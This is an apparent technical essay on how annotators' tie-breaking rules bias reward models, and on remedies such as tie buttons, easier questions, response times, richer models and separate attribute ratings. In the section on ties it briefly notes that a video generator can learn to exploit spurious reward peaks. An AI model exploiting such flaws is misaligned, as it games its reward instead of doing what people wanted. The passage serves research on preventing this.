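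These are the clearest descriptions in work on AI of people turning to a rule because a choice is close, but they are self-reports from a few people, each interviewed about three decisions. When every relevant feature favoured one patient, participants decided quickly, and their explanations didn't reveal how they ranked the features. Someone who always went by years of life and someone who weighed everything would have answered those easy questions the same way, so we can't conclude from the interviews that anyone's rule changed between easy and hard questions.

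During the interview, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature should count. One first ruled out the number of hours a patient could work, then used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Keswani and colleagues see this as people learning what they think, which is neither noise nor a shortcut. A reward model fitted to both the early and the late answers would average the person's current opinion with one they no longer hold.

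The participants who relied on one feature didn't all use the same one. Given the same two patients, a participant who went by years of life chose one, and a participant who went by time on the waiting list chose the other. In pooled data these answers cancel out, as random choices would. A rule can bias a reward model only if many annotators share it. That is easier to imagine with chatbot answers, because everyone can easily see which answer is longer or contains a list.

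## Do skip buttons, easier questions or richer models help?

Developers can try to reduce the bias from tie-breaking rules without knowing how common the rules are. They can let annotators skip close comparisons, ask about clearer ones, record how long people take, or fit a model that allows for rules. Most of these methods treat difficulty as a source of noise, and some make the bias worse if people use a rule to decide near ties.

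### Letting annotators call a tie

The simplest remedy is an "about equal" button. The reward model then needs a formula for how often people press it. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one in 1967, on the assumption that judges can't detect differences below some threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(r_A − r_B − α)
P(B wins) = σ(r_B − r_A − α)
P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With α at zero, this is the Bradley-Terry formula and nobody calls a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets α to ln 3, or about 1.1, so that equally good options tie half the time. In the conflicted near tie, where A is better by 0.2, A wins 28.9% of the time, B wins 21.4%, and people call a tie 49.6% of the time. If A were better by 3, they would call a tie 11% of the time.

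Most data sets have no such button. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if people who would have called a tie must choose anyway. They assume these people choose at random, which is the noise hypothesis. A then gets half the ties and wins 53.7% of the comparisons, so the fitted difference is 0.15 instead of 0.2. Liu and colleagues correct for this by enlarging the fitted differences.

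If people break ties by quality rather than at random, A gets all of them. The fitted difference is then far too large, and the correction makes it even larger.

| What happens when the options seem about equal | A's share of choices | Fitted difference (true value 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People call a tie, and the model includes ties | 28.9%, with 49.6% ties | 0.20 |
| People call a tie, and developers drop it | 57.4% | 0.30 |
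| People must choose and toss a coin | 53.7% | 0.15 |
| People must choose and go by quality | 78.6% | 1.30 |
| People go by quality, and developers correct for coin tosses | 78.6% | 1.64 |

The skip button therefore helps most when people would otherwise use a rule, provided that they press it. The third row shows that forcing people to choose does little harm when they pick at random.

The second row depends on the formula. Roger Davidson proposed another model of ties in 1970, in which the odds of A beating B stay the same however many ties people call. Under his model, dropping the ties would leave the fitted difference at 0.2.

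### What tests with ties have found

Liu and colleagues tried their correction on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which people had to choose between two answers. It raised a small model's accuracy on new comparisons from 53% to 60%. They also trained a larger model with the correction and had two other language models compare its answers with those of an uncorrected model. The two judges picked the corrected model's answer in 56% and 54% of the comparisons where they picked a winner.

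They also wanted to train on ties but had no suitable data from people, so they asked the same two language models to find ties among more than 160,000 comparisons. One found 847 and the other 3,553. Other studies suggest that models are poor substitutes for people in judging ties. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called ties in 14% to 18% of 13,952 comparisons, depending on which aspect of an argument they judged, while one small model did so in up to 92%. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-question chats and often missed the ties that people had called. Newer models may do better.

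For each sentence, Chen and colleagues treated the two machine translations with the closest automatic quality scores as a tie and the two with the most different scores as a clear pair. Adding the ties to ordinary direct preference optimization made translations worse, but this didn't happen when training used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula, which also kept the trained model closer to the starting model.

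Their most useful result is that a model trained only on clear pairs, using the Rao-Kupper formula, recognised 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties. Training on ties with the same formula changed these figures to 75% and 72%. The model trained on clear pairs usually predicted that one of two tied translations was almost certain to win. Developers who drop close comparisons, as Llama 3's developers did, therefore shouldn't expect a reward model that scores close answers similarly.

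More recent work uses ties to stop reward models from relying on irrelevant features. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains a reward model for generated videos on wins and ties, argues that training on wins alone can create spurious peaks in the reward, which a video generator learns to exploit. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds pairs that are equally good but differ in an irrelevant attribute. For example, a list and a paragraph with the same content would teach the model not to score an answer higher just for being a list. The method picks the ties on which the existing model most strongly favours one answer, and these reduced reliance on irrelevant attributes about as much as a larger random selection did.

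This could undo a formatting rule that annotators had followed, but developers would need separate evidence that the answers were equally good. If annotators had no tie button and chose the list, their labels would show only that the list won.

Including ties doesn't always make much difference. *RENEW* (2026) used comparisons supplied by a program and counted each tie as half a win for each side. Including ties this way had mixed effects, and most differences were within the margin of error.

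### What people mean by "about equal"

People may press a skip button because they are indifferent, because each option has a large advantage over the other, or because they want to save effort. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates clear preferences from two kinds of indecision, one in which the choice is important but conflicted and one in which it is too trivial to be worth settling. Forcing an answer records clear preferences and both kinds of indecision the same way. It can also distort what a program learns about someone's priorities if the person abandons the assumed decision process to reach an answer. A single tie button avoids forcing an answer but still mixes the two kinds of indecision.

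Draws may also depend more on the question than on how closely matched the competitors are. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three data sets in which people compared chatbots, with draws in 30% to 40% of contests. Draws were over a third more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones. If two chatbots both correctly name the capital of France, a draw doesn't show that they are equally good in general. When a rating system stopped updating its scores after draws, its predictions of later contests improved by 1% to 3%.

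More specific buttons can separate some of these meanings. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators one button for two equally good answers and another for answers that were both bad or impossible to judge. A third button for "each is better in a different way" would let annotators report conflict, but they could still press any button to save effort.

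Dropping the skipped pairs can also bias the estimate, because the people who skip may differ from those who answer. In the earlier example, 30% of the answers are based on quality alone, and the fitted difference is 0.78 instead of 0.2. Suppose the people who weigh both attributes now skip half the time, while those who go by quality never skip. Skipping then removes only careful answers. Out of every 100 people, 35 weigh the attributes and answer, and 30 go by quality. A wins 76% of the recorded answers, and the fitted difference rises to 1.14.

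*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) corrects for a related problem, in which some comparisons are missing because people never encountered both items. It weights each recorded comparison by one divided by its estimated chance of being recorded. If developers could estimate this chance for every annotator, answers from those who skip half the time would count double. But this would only bring the fitted difference back to 0.78, because the rule was already in the data before anyone could skip.

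### Asking easier questions

Developers can also avoid near ties when they choose what to ask. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but the question is useless because the owner can't tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, gives its highest score to a question with two identical options.

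They choose questions by information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the person's preferences were known

The first part measures how hard the answer is for the robot to predict, and the second how unsure the person would be, so a good question has an answer that is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give. Suppose the robot considers two sets of preferences equally likely. If people would toss a coin under either set, both parts equal 1 bit and the robot gains no information. If people with one set would certainly choose A and people with the other would certainly choose B, the second part is zero and the robot gains 1 bit. If they would make these choices only 90% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits.

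Bıyık and colleagues tested this on people. 15 participants used two computer simulations (driving a car and tossing objects into baskets), and 12 used a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. They had to choose an option every time, as only simulated users could answer "about equal", which was modelled with the Rao-Kupper formula.

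The study wasn't designed to detect tie-breaking rules. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers, and this might have prompted some to choose by the top feature. The method also uses a logit model to predict a person's uncertainty, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as that model. Someone who always chooses by quality finds a near tie easy, so ratings of ease wouldn't reveal the rule.

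Easy questions are also less informative, and how much less depends on what makes them easy. If A is both better and cheaper, the answers reveal nothing about how people trade quality against price. But a question can be fairly easy and still involve a trade-off. Suppose A is better by 1 point on quality and only 0.5 worse on price. A then leads by 1.5, and 82% of people choose it. Each answer provides about 60% as much information about the weight on quality as an answer to the conflicted near tie, so a survey needs about two-thirds more answers to provide the same information.

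That is a modest drawback if it keeps a tie-breaking rule out of the data. But the estimate now relies on the logit formula, which uses how often people pick a clearly better option to infer where their preferences would switch. Without this formula, easy questions can only set bounds on that switching point. If people will pay 1 more for a point of quality but not 3 more, they might switch anywhere in between. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, makes the general point that preference data don't fully determine the reward outside the cases they cover.

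Comparing answers to different prompts is another way to get easier pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that such pairs differ more in reward on average than two answers to the same prompt. Its proof that the larger difference makes labels more accurate assumes that accuracy depends only on the difference in reward. Shubatt and Yang's results suggest that it also depends on trade-offs, which made choices harder even when the difference in value stayed the same. A good poem and a mediocre explanation of tax law may differ a lot in quality and still be hard to compare.

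### Timing the answer

A slow answer can suggest that two options are close. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a rate set by the difference in utility until it reaches a boundary for one of the options. It resembles the accumulation model of deferral, without the time limit. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the boundaries at +1/2 and −1/2. If d is the difference in reward, the probability of choosing A is then σ(d), as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average decision time, in arbitrary units, is

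average time = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

This is 0.249 for the conflicted near tie and 0.151 for a difference of 3. Response times are especially useful for clear pairs. People choose A 98% of the time when it is better by 4 and 99% of the time when it is better by 5, so their choices barely distinguish the two differences, but they should be 18% faster when the difference is 5. Recording times could recover some of the information lost by asking easy questions.

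The model also gives a direct way to estimate the difference:

d = (A's share − B's share) / (2 × average time)

In the near tie, A's share exceeds B's by 0.0997, and dividing this by twice the average time of 0.249 gives the correct value of 0.2. Now suppose 30% of people decide on quality alone and take a fifth as long as the others. A's lead grows to 0.370, the average time falls to 0.189, and the estimate becomes 0.98. An estimate from the choices alone would be 0.78. Including the times adds to the bias because, in the model, a quick answer implies a strong preference, but these people were quick because they considered only one attribute.

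Even without such rules, real response times have been hard to use. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group, such as one annotator's answers, because some people are faster than others. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster comparisons. With simulated response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

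Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, a data set of real comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, but response times didn't help. They think this may be because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which took extra time. Reading time is another obstacle. Li and colleagues separate the time spent deciding from the rest of the response time, but this must be difficult when people form an opinion as they read.

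Other signs of strong preferences gave mixed results on MultiPref. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Using people's own labels of their preferences as slight or clear improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement worked best, but if all four people settle a near tie by the same rule, such as choosing the answer with a list, the method treats their unanimous vote as a strong preference.

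*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference of a mixed group without knowing who gave which answer. This could help with the kidney question on which each person was consistent but the group split almost evenly. The method still assumes a diffusion process and, according to the paper, the standard data sets for training language models don't yet record response times.

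### Modelling the rule

A richer model can allow for rules directly. If a share w of answers go by quality and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry formula, then in a pair where A has the better quality,

P(A over B) = w + (1 − w)·σ(r_A − r_B)

If w is 30% and the true difference is 0.2, this gives the 68% share from the earlier example. But a difference of 0.78 with no rule gives the same share, so the developer can't work out both numbers from one pair and needs pairs with other price differences. If A's price is so much worse that its reward is 8 lower than B's, the mixture predicts that 30% of people still choose A, while a weighted sum predicts that almost nobody does.

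That comparison works only if people use the rule for every choice. If they use it only for near ties, nobody chooses the overpriced A either, and the developer may conclude there is no rule. To detect this, the model would need a different w for close pairs, and the data would need many such pairs with varied trade-offs.

A richer model can also use the wrong rule. *A Random Rule Model* includes twelve simple rules for lotteries, each of which recommends one option or abstains when it can't rank them. Allowing rules to abstain is natural, but there is no agreed list of rules for judging chatbot answers. If 30% of annotators really care only about quality, a model that labels their answers as a shortcut and removes them will discard their values, lowering the fitted difference from 0.78 to 0.2.

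Some richer models describe differences between annotators without describing the rules they follow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, a single Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers much like a Borda count, a voting method that scores each candidate by how often voters rank it above the others. Annotators who follow a rule therefore get as many votes as anyone else. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward models, which learn a few shared reward functions and give each annotator a small set of weights on them. A few comparisons are enough to fit a new person. But the weights are the same for easy and hard pairs, so someone who goes by quality only in near ties would look like someone who always values quality a little more.

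*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) comes closer to addressing shortcuts. It aims to learn the judgement people would make after considering everything relevant, and treats their actual answers as measurements of that judgement, filtered by limited attention. As with the mixture, what the model recovers depends on its assumptions about what people overlooked.

### Rating attributes separately

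Developers can spare annotators the trade-off by asking about one attribute at a time. For *EditReward* (2025), by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, trained annotators gave edited images two separate scores from 1 to 4, one for following the instructions and one for visual quality. The data set contains more than 200,000 pairs. Annotators agreed more about instructions than about visual quality (0.67 against 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). A single overall score would have hidden this difference.

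The ratings also distinguish between kinds of ties. Wu and colleagues found that images with the same overall score often had opposite strengths. They put each such pair into the training data twice, once with each image as the winner, and report that training became smoother and gains on new data steadier. A model fits the two labels best by giving each image a 50% chance of winning, so the labels record that the images are tied but not which image is better at what.

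The developer still has to combine the separate ratings. Suppose one image scores 4 for instructions and 2 for visual quality, while another scores 3 on both. The images tie if the developer adds the scores, but the second wins if the developer uses each image's lower score. Wu and colleagues tried both methods. Separate ratings replace each annotator's hidden rule with one the developer chooses openly, which is easier to criticise and change but isn't necessarily closer to what people value.

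Some developers prescribe a full order of priority. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares legal answers first on whether they rightly attempt the question, then on whether the sources support them, then on correctness and finally on completeness. The first criterion on which two answers differ decides the comparison. Discarding ties left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when answers were otherwise tied. These prescribed lexicographic rules suit tasks where polish should never make up for a false statement, but they don't show how people would trade off the attributes if left to themselves.

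### Training people to fit the model

Developers can try to make people decide as the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this on tasks with a sequence of decisions. They showed people the quantities that the assumed model uses, trained them to follow the model, or changed the wording of the question. Showing the quantities is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Changing the wording moved people towards either of the two models studied, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

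These experiments used real people, which few tests of the remedies do. But the two models differ in how they evaluate a sequence of actions, not in how people settle near ties. Nobody in this work has shown that training stops annotators from using a tie-breaking rule. Training could also teach people to give answers that fit the formula without helping them express what they care about, and researchers couldn't tell the difference from a better fit.

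### Annotators made of code

Researchers often test these methods on simulated annotators because real ones are slow and expensive. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used set for reinforcement learning that includes several kinds of irrational behaviour. According to *RIME* (2024), each simulated annotator, or "teacher", compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour using true rewards available to the program. The "equal" teacher calls a tie when the rewards are close. The "mistake" teacher gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability. The "myopic" teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip. The "skip" teacher declines to answer when both clips have low rewards, whether or not the choice is close.

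None of these teachers weighs every attribute in clear comparisons but settles close ones by a single attribute. A method can therefore do well with all of them and still fail when such a rule biases the reward. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making in complex discrete choice tasks* (2026) simulates a chooser closer to this case, who follows a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser goes through the attributes in a random order, decides by the first one on which the options differ by more than 0.2, and picks at random if none does.

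This chooser uses its rule for every pair, so it would have to be modified to imitate someone who uses a rule only when a choice is hard. One version could draw on the 30% of quality-based answers in the worked examples. Researchers could then check whether a tie button, easier questions or response times brought the fitted difference closer to 0.2. The results would depend on how often the simulated annotator pressed the button and how quickly it used the rule, and those numbers would have to come from experiments with people.
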